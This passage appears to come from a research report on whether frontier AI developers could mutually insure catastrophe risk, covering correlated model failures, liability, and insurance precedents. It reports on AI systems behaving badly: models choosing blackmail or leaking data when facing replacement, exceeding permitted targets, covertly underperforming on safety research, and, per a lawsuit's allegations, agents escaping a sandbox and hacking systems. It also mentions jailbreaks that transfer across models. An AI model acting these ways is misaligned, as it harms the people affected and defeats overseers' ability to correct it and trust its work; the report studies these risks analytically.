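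Whether to remove the effect of question difficulty depends on what the number is for. Someone who wants to know whether developers should use more varied training methods should remove it, since different methods might not make a hard question easier. An insurer should usually keep it. Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs that shared failures matter in practice whatever their cause. If one hard situation led five developers' models to cause harm in the same year, the pool would have to pay five claims even if the models had nothing else in common.

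Models can also fail in the same way because their training data left something out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for models that sort cases into two classes. Suppose a rare situation makes up one in a million of the cases from which developers draw their data. A set of a million cases has a 37% chance of not including it, while a set of five million has a 0.7% chance. If several developers use the same set and it doesn't include the situation, all their models will miss it, and training again on the same data will not help. Catastrophes are likely to begin in unusual situations, so shared gaps like this may matter more to a pool than shared errors on common questions.

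### Blackmail and other misbehaviour

Tests of harmful behaviour are more relevant to catastrophes than tests with chemistry questions, but there are far fewer of them. In the 2025 blackmail experiments mentioned earlier, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. Its assigned goal was harmless, but the company then planned to replace it or changed direction in conflict with that goal.

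In tests, models from every developer did something seriously harmful in at least some cases, such as blackmailing officials or leaking information, when they had no other way to keep their position or reach their goal. In one version of the test, leading models from the major companies used blackmail 65% to 96% of the time, according to VentureBeat. The researchers said the consistency showed this was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach" (Fortune, 2025).

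The experiment is good evidence that no developer had trained its models to reliably avoid this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how correlated their failures were. If two models each choose blackmail 80% of the time, both will choose it in 64% of paired trials even if their choices are independent. To measure the correlation, researchers would have to test the models in many different scenarios and see whether they misbehaved in the same ones. Anthropic also designed the scenarios to leave the models few acceptable options, and real companies would rarely create such a situation, let alone several companies at once.

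Some attacks that get past one developer's safeguards also work on other developers' models, although the universal attacks Trout and colleagues knew of were only proofs of concept.

Other misbehaviour can vary greatly from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

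OpenAI then found a different fault that only the newer model had. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research into making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

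If two models from the same company can have such different faults, two from rival companies certainly can. But OpenAI compared only its own models, so rivals' models may have had either fault without anyone noticing. Measurements can also go out of date quickly. A pool that tested its members' models in the summer would have found one fault shortly before it disappeared and missed another that appeared soon afterwards.

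### Why error correlations cannot be used as ρ

The table shows how well a pool of six developers would work if their losses were as correlated as their models' errors on these tests. It applies the formula for the effective number of members to Chen's average correlations between two models' errors.

| Test | Models tested | Correlation between errors | Effective number of members out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
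| Competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Mix of fairly easy tests | 15 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Harder general knowledge | 15 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0.25 | 2.7 |

The results depend heavily on the subject, and there is no reason to think that catastrophes resemble mathematics problems more than programming problems. Even if every test had given the same correlation, an insurance pool would need a different measure.

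The correlation between two models' errors on a benchmark depends mostly on their frequent mistakes, so it can hide a rare disastrous one that they share, just as everyday losses can hide a shared catastrophe in developers' yearly accounts. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions, and each gets 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, 500 of which are the same for both. Each model also makes one mistake that would be disastrous outside the test. The correlation between their errors is 0.444 if the disastrous mistakes are on different questions and 0.445 if they are on the same question. The pool's survival might depend on whether the models share that mistake, but nobody would notice such a small difference in the results.

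Testing only for disastrous mistakes would avoid this problem, but it would take an impractical number of tests. Butler and Finelli argued this about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that when failures are extremely rare, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

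Suppose two models each make a disastrous mistake on one task in a million. If their failures are independent, both fail on one task in a trillion. If the correlation is just 0.01, both fail on about one task in 100 million, which is 10,000 times as often. Even with that correlation, a researcher who gave both models the same ten million tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no joint failures, so seeing none would be little evidence that the failures are independent.

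The largest difference is that every model in a benchmark faces the same question, while developers' models do different work for different customers. Suppose two developers' models would make the same disastrous mistake in one rare situation, and each developer's customers independently have a 1% chance of creating that situation in any given year. Both models would always fail a test of that situation, but both developers would have a disaster in the same year only about once in 10,000 years. The correlation between their losses would therefore be zero.

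Two developers could also face enormous claims in the same week even if their models never gave the same wrong answer, for example if one intruder stole both models and used them to attack hospitals. No benchmark measures whether one event could cause the same failure at several companies before anyone fixed it, or whether each company would then owe damages. An insurer would need to know both to estimate the correlation between losses from the correlation between errors.

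## Would one shared flaw bring claims against several developers at once?

A flaw that several developers share will often bring a claim against only one of them, because several other things must happen before anyone has to pay, and each can happen at one developer but not the rest. The exceptions are attacks that strike several models together and damage that stays hidden for years, which can bring claims against several developers at once. Courts can also create joint claims against developers whose models have nothing in common, and a catastrophe at one developer can leave the others unable to pay for it.

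### From a flaw to a claim

If two developers' models share a hidden flaw, one developer may owe compensation for a catastrophe it caused without the other owing anything. For the pool to owe a second payment, something must trigger the flaw in the other developer's model, and the flaw must cause another catastrophe. Victims must then prove that this model caused their losses, a court must hold its developer liable, and the claim must fall in the same year as the first.

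The chances in this table are invented, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it has already happened.

| What must happen at the rival | If the flaw strikes one developer first | If attackers strike everyone at once |
|---|---|---|
| Something triggers the flaw before the rival fixes it | 30% | 90% |
| The result is a catastrophe | 50% | 90% |
| Victims prove that the rival's model caused it | 70% | 70% |
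| A court holds the rival liable | 90% | 90% |
| The claim falls in the same period | 80% | 100% |
| All of these | 7.6% | 51% |

If the flaw strikes one developer first, the correlation between two developers' claims is only about 0.08. Six developers would then spread risk as well as 4.4 independent ones (their effective number), even though all six have the flaw. If attackers strike all six at once, the correlation is about 0.5 and the effective number falls to 1.7.

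Victims may be unable to prove causation even when the damage is enormous. They need records of what a model did, and the developer or its customer usually holds them. Trout warns that a company can reduce its liability without making anyone safer, for example by destroying evidence of its own negligence.

Sometimes victims know that one of several products harmed them but cannot tell which. This happened with DES, a drug that many companies made and that harmed the daughters of women who took it. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California allowed the daughters to recover damages from the makers in proportion to each company's share of the market. A similar ruling about AI could turn one catastrophe into a claim on every developer. It would divide the damages among the developers without increasing the total, which is part of what the pool is meant to do.

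Courts hesitate to hold a company liable for a crime that someone else committed with its product, unless the crime was foreseeable. The first developer whose model is used in a catastrophe might escape liability by arguing that it was unforeseeable, but a rival whose model has the same flaw could hardly make that argument about a later one.

### Why a second catastrophe may not follow

A criminal who wants help designing a pathogen needs only one model that will provide it. Suppose the same jailbreak works on six developers' models, and each year there is a 6% chance that a criminal picks one of them at random and causes a catastrophe. Each developer then has a 1% chance of a claim each year, but no two ever have claims in the same year. The correlation between their claims is about −0.01 and the effective number is 6.3, so the pool does a little better than if the developers' losses were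 independent.

Real attackers would look for the model that is easiest to jailbreak. Trout notes that when one company strengthens its security, others may become more attractive targets. If the pool gave one member a discount for blocking the jailbreak, attackers might use it on another member's model instead, and the pool would face the same claim. The pool's expected loss would fall much less than the first member's risk until the weakest members had blocked the jailbreak too.

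A first catastrophe can also warn the other developers. Suppose a shared flaw causes a catastrophe at each developer about once every ten years, at random, and rivals need 30 days after the first catastrophe to fix it. A given rival then has a 0.8% chance of having its own catastrophe during those 30 days. If nobody works out what went wrong, that rival's chance over the next year is 9.5%.

But attackers can also learn from news of the event how to exploit the flaw. If they then succeed against each unrepaired model about once every ten days, a given rival has only a 5% chance of going 30 days without a successful attack if it leaves the flaw in place. The pool therefore benefits if the affected developer tells its rivals about the flaw privately before describing it in public.

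Developers that run their models on their own computers can withdraw or restrict them within hours, much faster than anyone can repair a reactor. A developer such as DeepSeek, which lets people download its models, cannot recall the copies, so it might face claims over a flaw long after correcting the version it runs itself.

### Attacks, interacting agents and hidden damage

Quick repairs give an attacker a reason to strike every developer at once. If an attacker finds a flaw in five developers' models and expects all five to fix it after the first attack, the attacker gains the most by exploiting it in all five on the same day. Such an attack is more plausible from a government or a large criminal group that wants widespread disruption than from someone who wants one dangerous answer from a model.

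Outside insurance might not help much after such an attack. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. An attack by a foreign government on power companies that rely on AI agents could fall under both exclusions. A pool that adopted the same exclusions would stay solvent only because it didn't pay the victims.

Agents from different developers could also cause a disaster together even if none of them has a flaw that would be dangerous alone. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, for example, agents crash a market by reacting to one another's sales. But Trout thinks developers are unlikely to owe damages for many harms of this kind under current law, because it would be hard to show whose agent caused which harm. The damage would be highly correlated, but it might never lead to claims against the developers.

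Slow damage has the opposite effect, because harm done in different years can lead to losses in the same year. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. AI could cause something similar if coding agents left a subtle weakness in their customers' software and nobody noticed for years.

Suppose six developers' agents all do this for ten years, and each developer's agents cause $500 million of damage a year, for a total of $30 billion. A claims-made policy covers claims that victims make during the policy year, so the whole $30 billion falls in the year of discovery. An occurrence policy covers harm that happened during the policy year, so $3 billion falls in each of the ten years. If the pool pays at most $10 billion for any one year, victims receive $10 billion under the claims-made policy and the full $30 billion under the occurrence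 policy.

The occurrence policy pays more, but it still strains members, who must raise all the money at about the same time. Some of the pool's early members may also have closed. Trout notes that deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, are useless once the policyholder no longer exists.

Discovering one failure can lead to the discovery of others. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It cites reports that several developers then investigated dozens, and eventually thousands, of other incidents in which models had acted without human direction. If this account is correct, a search that began with one developer's failure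 uncovered several developers' older failures within a few months. If those incidents had been catastrophes, a claims-made pool would have received the claims together even though the events were unrelated.

### How one ruling can reach every developer

Legal correlation is the tendency of developers to owe money at the same time because the same law applies to all of them. If a court decided that a developer must pay for harm its model helps a criminal cause, two companies could both be liable even if their models had no technical similarity.

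Suppose six developers each face a $5 billion lawsuit and have a 20% chance of losing. Their expected combined loss is $6 billion. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six lose is about 1 in 15,600. If the cases depend on the same legal question and one high court answers it, there is a 20% chance that all six lose and owe $30 billion.

In the United States, such a ruling usually applies to past as well as future conduct, so it can create claims for harm spread over several years, as far back as the deadline for suing allows. California's highest court has particular influence because its interpretation of state law binds every lower court in the state, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based there. Courts elsewhere could still disagree.

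How much a ruling against one developer exposes others depends on the court's reasoning. If a developer loses because its managers ignored their own test results, a rival that acted on its results faces little risk from the ruling. If the court decides that the industry's usual testing is careless, every developer that tests the same way is exposed. Strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it was careful, exposes the most developers because they differ most in how careful they were, and it makes that difference irrelevant. Trout's proposal for frontier developers includes strict liability partly because it leaves companies and insurers less room to save money through legal tactics. That is a good reason to include it, but a pool would have to accept more correlated claims.

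Unexpected changes in liability can drive insurers out of a market, as they helped do in the American liability crisis of the 1980s. A pool would usually have more warning of a ruling than of an attack, because appeals take years. It could raise premiums during the appeals, and lawmakers could change the rule.

The members would also have a reason to keep the first case from reaching a verdict, since a settlement sets no precedent. Something similar happened after the Three Mile Island accident, when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing information about both companies began to emerge. They settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear operators, according to an account that Trout cites. A similar settlement between an AI developer and its victims might protect the pool from a run of claims, but it could also hide evidence that rivals need to fix their own models.

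### Two lawsuits against several developers

Plaintiffs brought two lawsuits in late 2026 that each named several frontier developers. Both contain allegations, not findings.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They point mainly to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

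An antitrust conspiracy needs at least two members, so a conspiracy among developers would expose several of them to claims at once. Under American law, successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and collect the full amount from any one conspirator. If developers conspired and one went bankrupt, the others would owe its share. An insurance pool for catastrophes would probably exclude antitrust claims, but its own safety rules might prompt a similar lawsuit unless a law authorised them.

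On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They allege that the companies have broken the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

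The November case is more relevant to a catastrophe pool because the plaintiffs allege a weakness that all the defendants share. They argue that no developer fully understands its models or can reliably control them. But their examples are separate incidents. They cite OpenAI models that tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database, and Anthropic models that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. To support their case against all five companies, the plaintiffs also quote warnings from individual companies, including Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of insurance.

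A lawsuit that names five companies is weak evidence that all five will have to pay, because plaintiffs can easily add defendants. The November plaintiffs also want a court order rather than compensation, so even a complete victory would leave the pool with no damages to cover. The two cases are better evidence that developers can face legal trouble together whatever they do, since one group of plaintiffs objects that the companies agreed to slow down and the other wants a court to stop them.

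### Four ways to fail

The table compares four cases a pool might face. "Misuse" here means a criminal uses one developer's model to cause a catastrophe. In a loss of control, AI systems cause harm by acting in ways that nobody directed and that people cannot easily stop.

| Case | Developers likely to be liable | When the claims arise | Could anyone still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of one model | Usually one | After one event, with time for rivals to fix the flaw | Yes, if the other developers keep their customers and investors |
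| Simultaneous cyberattack | Several, if victims can prove which models were at fault | From the same few days | Only in part, because the payers have large losses of their own |
| Loss of control | One at first, or several if similar models fail or interact | Over days or years, perhaps after a long delay | Yes for a limited incident, but perhaps nobody for the worst |
| Legal ruling | Every developer to which the reasoning applies | Soon after the ruling, for harm from many years | Usually, because the models still work and appeals allow time to save |

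A legal ruling probably produces the most correlated claims of the four, but a pool might survive it more easily than a cyberattack, because the developers would still have products to sell and could often pay over several years. A pool is most useful in cases of misuse, because one developer has a huge bill and the others may have none.

Loss of control covers such a wide range of harm that one answer would be misleading. The incidents in the November lawsuit caused limited damage, and the companies involved could pay for similar ones without a pool. At the other extreme, Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that even governments could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence. Correlation between developers hardly matters in that case, since one developer's failure would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

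### Paying after the whole industry loses value

As Japan's nuclear shutdown showed, one catastrophe can leave the other members of a pool short of money even if only one member is liable. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that someone may become less able to pay just as they owe more. The correlation between claims doesn't measure this risk, and could be zero even when the risk exists.

Suppose misuse of one developer's model causes $100 billion of damage. That developer goes bankrupt and pays nothing, so each of the other five owes $20 billion. Before the catastrophe, each was worth $400 billion and could have raised the money by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the company. If investors now think each is worth only $100 billion, the new shares must make up 17% of the company. If they think each is worth only $20 billion, the new shares must make up half. All five companies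 are also asking frightened investors for money in the same month.

The fall would hurt some members more than others. Trout examined in 2025 whether leading AI companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance might cover for one company. Google and Meta almost certainly could, but such a bill might have bankrupted Anthropic or OpenAI if their investors had lost confidence. Both companies have grown enormously since then, so the $20 billion threshold is out of date. The concern remains because they still depend on AI for nearly all their income, while Google and Meta can pay from advertising.

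If two of the five surviving members could not pay, the other three would owe $33 billion each instead of $20 billion. The pool would then depend on the companies that needed it least, and even they would not be fully protected from another member's losses. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so after a disaster at Anthropic, Google would lose wealth and also owe the pool money.

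Three Mile Island led to a public and regulatory backlash that hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects an equivalent AI accident to do the same to the AI industry. Investors might sell their shares in other developers before learning whether those developers' models had the same flaw. If share prices collapsed, shareholders might sue the companies' directors. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus already mentions the rising cost of insurance for directors and officers.

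The government's response could determine whether the pool collects what its members owe. If officials thought AI was essential to the economy or national security, they might support the surviving developers with loans or contracts. If they blamed the whole industry, they might order a shutdown like Japan's. A freeze only on new models, which the November plaintiffs want, would hurt the developers slowly, but an order to withdraw existing models would cut off most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income at once.

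## What happened to other pools when one event struck many members?

Insurance has usually survived events that struck many policyholders at once, though seldom on the same terms. After the hurricanes of 2005, a mutual of energy companies lowered its payout limit for a single storm and lost about a quarter of its members. After 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed to share the cost. When commercial insurers stopped insuring doctors and manufacturers in the liability crises of the 1970s and 1980s, both groups founded their own insurers. Cyber insurers absorbed the losses from two worldwide incidents fairly easily, mainly because they paid for only a small part of the damage.

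### Oil Insurance Limited after Katrina and Rita

Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) is the closest precedent for a mutual of AI developers, because its members come from one industry and insure one another. *Diversifying Energy Industry Risk in the Gulf of Mexico* (Dismukes and Peters, 2011) traces OIL to a refinery explosion in Louisiana in 1967 and an oil spill off California in 1969, after which insurers charged energy companies more and covered less. Fifteen of those companies founded OIL in 1971. It mainly covers damage to members' own property, along with some pollution claims.

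By 2005, OIL had more than 80 members. It would pay one member up to $250 million for one accident, but no more than $1 billion in total for one event, however many members a storm struck, according to Insurance Journal's *OIL Hit by Ivan Posts $548 Million Net Loss in 2004* (2005).

OIL relies on its members instead of reinsurers, as Marsh's *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013) explains. It pays a claim, then recovers the money from all of them over the next five years, much as a retrospective premium would. Suppose OIL pays $1 billion after a storm and one member's share is 2%. That member owes $20 million in five yearly payments of $4 million. If it leaves OIL after the first payment, it must pay the other $16 million at once.

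Hurricanes Katrina and Rita crossed the Gulf of Mexico within a month of each other in 2005 and destroyed 115 oil and gas platforms. OIL was already weak because its shareholders' equity had fallen from $1.5 billion to $994 million during 2004, the year of Hurricane Ivan (ProgramBusiness, *Oil Insurance Ltd. Ratings Placed On Watch Negative*). OIL then lost $2.8 billion in 2005 (PropertyCasualty360, *Oil Insurance Ltd. Aggregation Limits Increased*, 2007).

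The event limit kept the loss from being larger. Members claimed about $2 billion for Katrina, and OIL had paid 40% of that, according to its 2010 figures. Even if it later paid up to the limit, members would have received only about half of what they claimed. For Rita, the figure was 55%. OIL had never covered most of the industry's risk. Dismukes and Peters calculate that it paid 11% of energy companies' losses from Katrina, while commercial insurers paid 42% and the companies bore the rest.

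OIL then collected nearly $900 million in extra payments from its members, and its standard premium rates rose by more than 450% before returning to near their 2002 level by 2008. On 23 September 2005, OIL moved $800 million out of a reserve for future claims to strengthen its accounts, but a week later the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) cut OIL's rating from A+ to A-. OIL also halved its event limit to $500 million, then raised it to $750 million in June 2007.

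Nine members left Oil Insurance on 1 January 2007, compared with two to four in an ordinary year (The Royal Gazette's *Nine Oil Insurance shareholders leave*). They faced a combined exit bill of $200 million (Insurance Insider's *OIL leak costs ex-members $200mn*). Thirteen more had left by June, one because of a merger, so 61 of the original 83 remained (Business Insurance's *13 more leaving energy mutual Oil Insurance* (2007)).

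Nine of the 12 members that chose to leave in June were utilities. S&P, quoted in Insurance Journal (2007), said OIL's higher premiums hurt utilities more because regulators limit how far they can raise their prices. World Insurance Report's *The Oil Group of Companies* adds that the storms pushed up energy prices, which benefited the great majority of OIL's members but very few utilities.

OIL responded by making companies with property exposed to hurricanes pay more of the cost. Under its 2013 rules, all members shared the first $300 million of Atlantic hurricane losses each year through a general pool. Above that, only members with exposed property paid, through one pool for onshore property and another for offshore. Suppose a storm left OIL with $700 million to recover from its members, all for offshore damage. A power company with 2% of the general pool and no property in the region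 would owe $6 million, compared with $14 million if all members shared the whole loss. An oil company with 2% of the general pool and 5% of the offshore pool would owe $26 million.

OIL also covered only 60% of each member's hurricane losses, up to $150 million. If a windstorm anywhere else cost OIL $750 million, similar restrictions would apply to that region from the next year, so members knew in advance how a disaster would change their cover. When OIL raised its general event limit to $1.2 billion for 2015, it left the hurricane limit at $750 million (Insurance Journal, 2014). In February 2017, OIL announced that it intended to stop covering offshore hurricane damage in the Gulf in 2018, which was part of the cover that had strained it most (Oil Insurance Limited, 2017). It still had more than fifty members.

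This is good evidence that a single-industry mutual can survive a shock to many of its members, even without reinsurers, if it has an event limit and members have promised in advance to pay later. But OIL asked much less of its members than an AI pool might. Its $1 billion event limit averaged $12 million per member, and each member had to own at least $1 billion in assets. The storms also made most members richer just as their bills arrived. An AI catastrophe would probably make developers poorer, so they might all be in the utilities' position.

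OIL could also separate hurricane risk from its other risks because members had refineries, mines and power plants elsewhere. Developers could not separate out a flaw that all of them shared. When OIL paid 40% of a claim, an oil company bore the other 60%. If a developers' pool paid 40% and the developer had no money left, injured third parties would bear the other 60%.

### Terrorism cover after 11 September

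The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. The claims came from buildings, aircraft, interrupted businesses, injured workers and life insurance, which insurers had treated as largely separate risks. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the cost, and many of them excluded terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal in January 2002. Insurers that had lost their reinsurance then excluded terrorism too. Lenders would not finance new buildings without terrorism cover, so construction projects stalled (Insurance Journal, 2026).

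Airlines lost part of their liability cover even faster. Within a week of the attacks, insurers gave notice that they would pay at most $50 million for harm to people and property on the ground from war or terrorism involving an aircraft. Airlines needed far more cover than that to keep flying, and governments provided it within days. Congress also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had, and set up a fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. This case is the closest of these to a catastrophe that leaves a few companies owing more than they can pay, and taxpayers covered much of the harm.

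Insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center spent years in court over whether the two plane crashes were one event or two. The policies covered about $3.5 billion per event, so a finding of two events could have doubled the payment. Juries found one event under some insurers' wording and two under others', so the leaseholder could recover at most about $4.6 billion. OIL avoids this argument for hurricanes by counting all damage from one named storm as a single event, wherever and whenever it happens. Flaws in AI models aren't named the way storms are, so a pool might struggle to decide whether attacks on three developers over two months were one event.

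Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, which may decline it, and commits the Treasury to paying part of large losses from terrorism. The Treasury pays only if it certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays its own losses, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance. Above that, it pays 20% and the government pays 80%, until the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.

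Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in those premiums and an attack costs it $700 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government pays the other $400 million. In many cases, the Treasury must later recover money through a surcharge on businesses' insurance, including that of businesses the attack didn't affect. The surcharge works like a retrospective premium with millions of payers.

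Terrorism cover came back, but the Treasury has never certified an attack, so the federal program has yet to pay a claim. The National Association of Realtors' *Insurance / Terrorism Insurance* says that insurers withdrew cover or charged much more when the program briefly lapsed or nearly did. The association lobbies for renewal, but its account fits what happened in 2002. Private insurers apparently still depend on the program 25 years after the attacks.

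Congress has renewed the Act four times, and it now runs until the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034, and the Senate passed its own seven-year extension on 28 September without a recorded vote. The House version would raise the smallest loss that can count as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million in 2029, according to Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. As of 29 September, the two chambers still had to agree on one text (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

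Britain had faced the same problem a decade earlier. After an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in London in 1992, reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover and insurers prepared to follow. In 1993, the government and the insurers created Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures its members against terrorist damage to commercial property. Members pay the first part of a loss, and Pool Re pays the rest from a fund of collected premiums. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re as much as it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums.

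Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims and never needed a Treasury loan. Its members were able to build up a large fund because disasters stayed moderate for long enough, but their ability to repay a loan after an enormous one is untested. Both countries' schemes also had to revisit what they covered as attacks changed. After the London Bridge attack in 2017, for example, businesses inside the police cordon lost trade without suffering any damage, and Pool Re did not cover such losses until Parliament changed the law.

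Terrorism insurance supports the case for public money when insurers cannot absorb a shared loss, and CSIS and others want something similar for AI. But terrorism insurers draw on a huge base of unrelated business, and they can collect from property owners who have nothing to do with the attack. The American scheme also would not cover a disaster that a model caused by accident. Even for deliberate attacks, Hermann questions in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* whether a program designed for physical terrorism could cope with a catastrophic cyberattack.

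### Doctors and manufacturers found their own insurers

A change in the law can raise claims everywhere, even without an accident. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American courts made it easier to sue doctors. Some allowed patients to sue years after treatment, once they discovered the harm, and some let experts from other towns testify about what a local doctor should have done. Claims rose, and around 1975 several malpractice insurers raised premiums steeply or left the market. Some doctors in California stopped all but emergency work in protest.

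Adding more doctors to a pool can't diversify away a ruling that applies to all of them. Suppose 5,000 doctors each have a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim. Their claims should total about $50 million a year, give or take $5 million. If a ruling doubles everyone's chance to 4%, the expected total rises to $100 million, far outside the usual variation. But this costs each doctor only $10,000 more a year, and doctors can recover some of it by charging higher fees.

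Doctors' associations therefore founded mutuals in many states, including New York in 1975. Many of these insurers sold claims-made policies, which let them raise the next year's premium after a ruling. Under occurrence policies, they would have owed money for years of past treatment already insured at the old price. Lawmakers helped by limiting what patients could win, as California did in 1975 when it capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. Insurers that doctors founded still cover a large share of the profession. But PHICO, which Pennsylvania's hospital association had founded, became insolvent in the early 2000s after expanding well beyond its home state.

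In 1985 and 1986 the shortage spread to manufacturers, cities and many other buyers of liability insurance. Courts had made companies pay for asbestos and pollution from decades earlier, and had often required insurers to pay under old policies. But insurers had also charged too little in the years before and were short of capital, so economists and lawyers still disagree about how much of the crisis the courts caused.

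Large companies founded two insurers, ACE in 1985 with 34 founders and XL in 1986 with 68, to cover losses above the amount that commercial insurers would still pay. The founders came from many industries, so a dangerous product at one rarely led to claims against the others. This variety gave them less protection against court decisions, which could increase liability for all of them at once.

ACE and XL could not stop courts from making policyholders pay their victims, but they could limit courts' power over the insurance contract. Their standard contract, the Bermuda Form, sends disputes between insurer and policyholder to private arbitrators in London instead of American juries. It also lets a policyholder combine many claims from one defect into a single loss with a single limit. This helps the policyholder reach the level at which cover begins and stops the insurer from having to pay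 the full limit more than once for the same defect.

Both insurers sold shares to the public in the early 1990s. ACE bought its rival Chubb in 2016 and took its name. Policyholders had provided the money when nobody else would, and outside investors joined once the business looked profitable. (Economists have a theory of why mutuals tend to appear when a shared risk is hard to price.)

ACE and XL are the best precedent for developers founding an insurer after the ordinary market turns them away. They suggest that such an insurer can be set up within a year or two and need not be permanent. But ACE could draw on dozens of different businesses, and the doctors could spread the cost of a ruling over thousands of people who each owed a little. Six developers that each owed $5 billion after one ruling could not spread the cost so widely.

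### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Cyber insurance is a commercial market, not a pool, but twice in recent years one software failure has caused losses at many companies. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at multinationals such as the drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk. Property Claim Services, which tracks insurance losses, put the insured cost at more than $3 billion.

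Most of that cost fell on property and other policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Insurers call this silent cyber exposure, which inspired the term "silent AI". Merck's property insurers refused to pay its claim of about $1.4 billion because their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck because the exclusion had traditionally referred to armed conflict. The last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

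Insurers changed their policy wording while the case went on. From 2020, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, required its members to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses. From March 2023, it required their specialist cyber policies to exclude government attacks that seriously impair another state's ability to function. The cyber insurance market still grew, but the worst kind of NotPetya-style attack might no longer be covered.

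On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, which models cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. CyberCube, another modelling company, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

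Insurers lost relatively little from the CrowdStrike outage because many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and large companies usually bear the first few million dollars of a loss themselves. Many insurers reconsidered how much they would pay when a supplier's software fails without an attack, but competition kept cyber insurance cheap and most of the cover stayed in place. CrowdStrike's contracts limited what it owed customers, but Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, still sued the company.

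The CrowdStrike outage is encouraging for routine AI failures, because it suggests that insurers may be able to absorb customers' losses if a developer can withdraw a bad update within hours. But the losses came from one vendor, and companies that used a rival's security software kept working. The outage is therefore evidence about how one vendor's customers suffer losses together. A comparable test of whether developers fail together would need two or more security companies to fail at once.

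The history of cyber insurance also gives reason to doubt that insurers would make developers much safer by default. CSIS notes that the market matured without a reliable way to verify policyholders' security, so insurers improved more at pricing the risk than at reducing it.

### Members, outside money and warning

The cases differ in who paid, where other money came from, and how clearly insurers had seen the danger beforehand.

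| Case | Who shared the losses | Outside money | Warning | Cover afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIL, 2005 | 83 energy companies | Little, since members repaid the losses | Good: storms were familiar and OIL had an event limit | Continued, with tighter hurricane limits |
| Terrorism, United States | Many insurers and reinsurers | The Treasury, from 2002 | Poor: most policies did not price terrorism separately | Shrank sharply, then returned |
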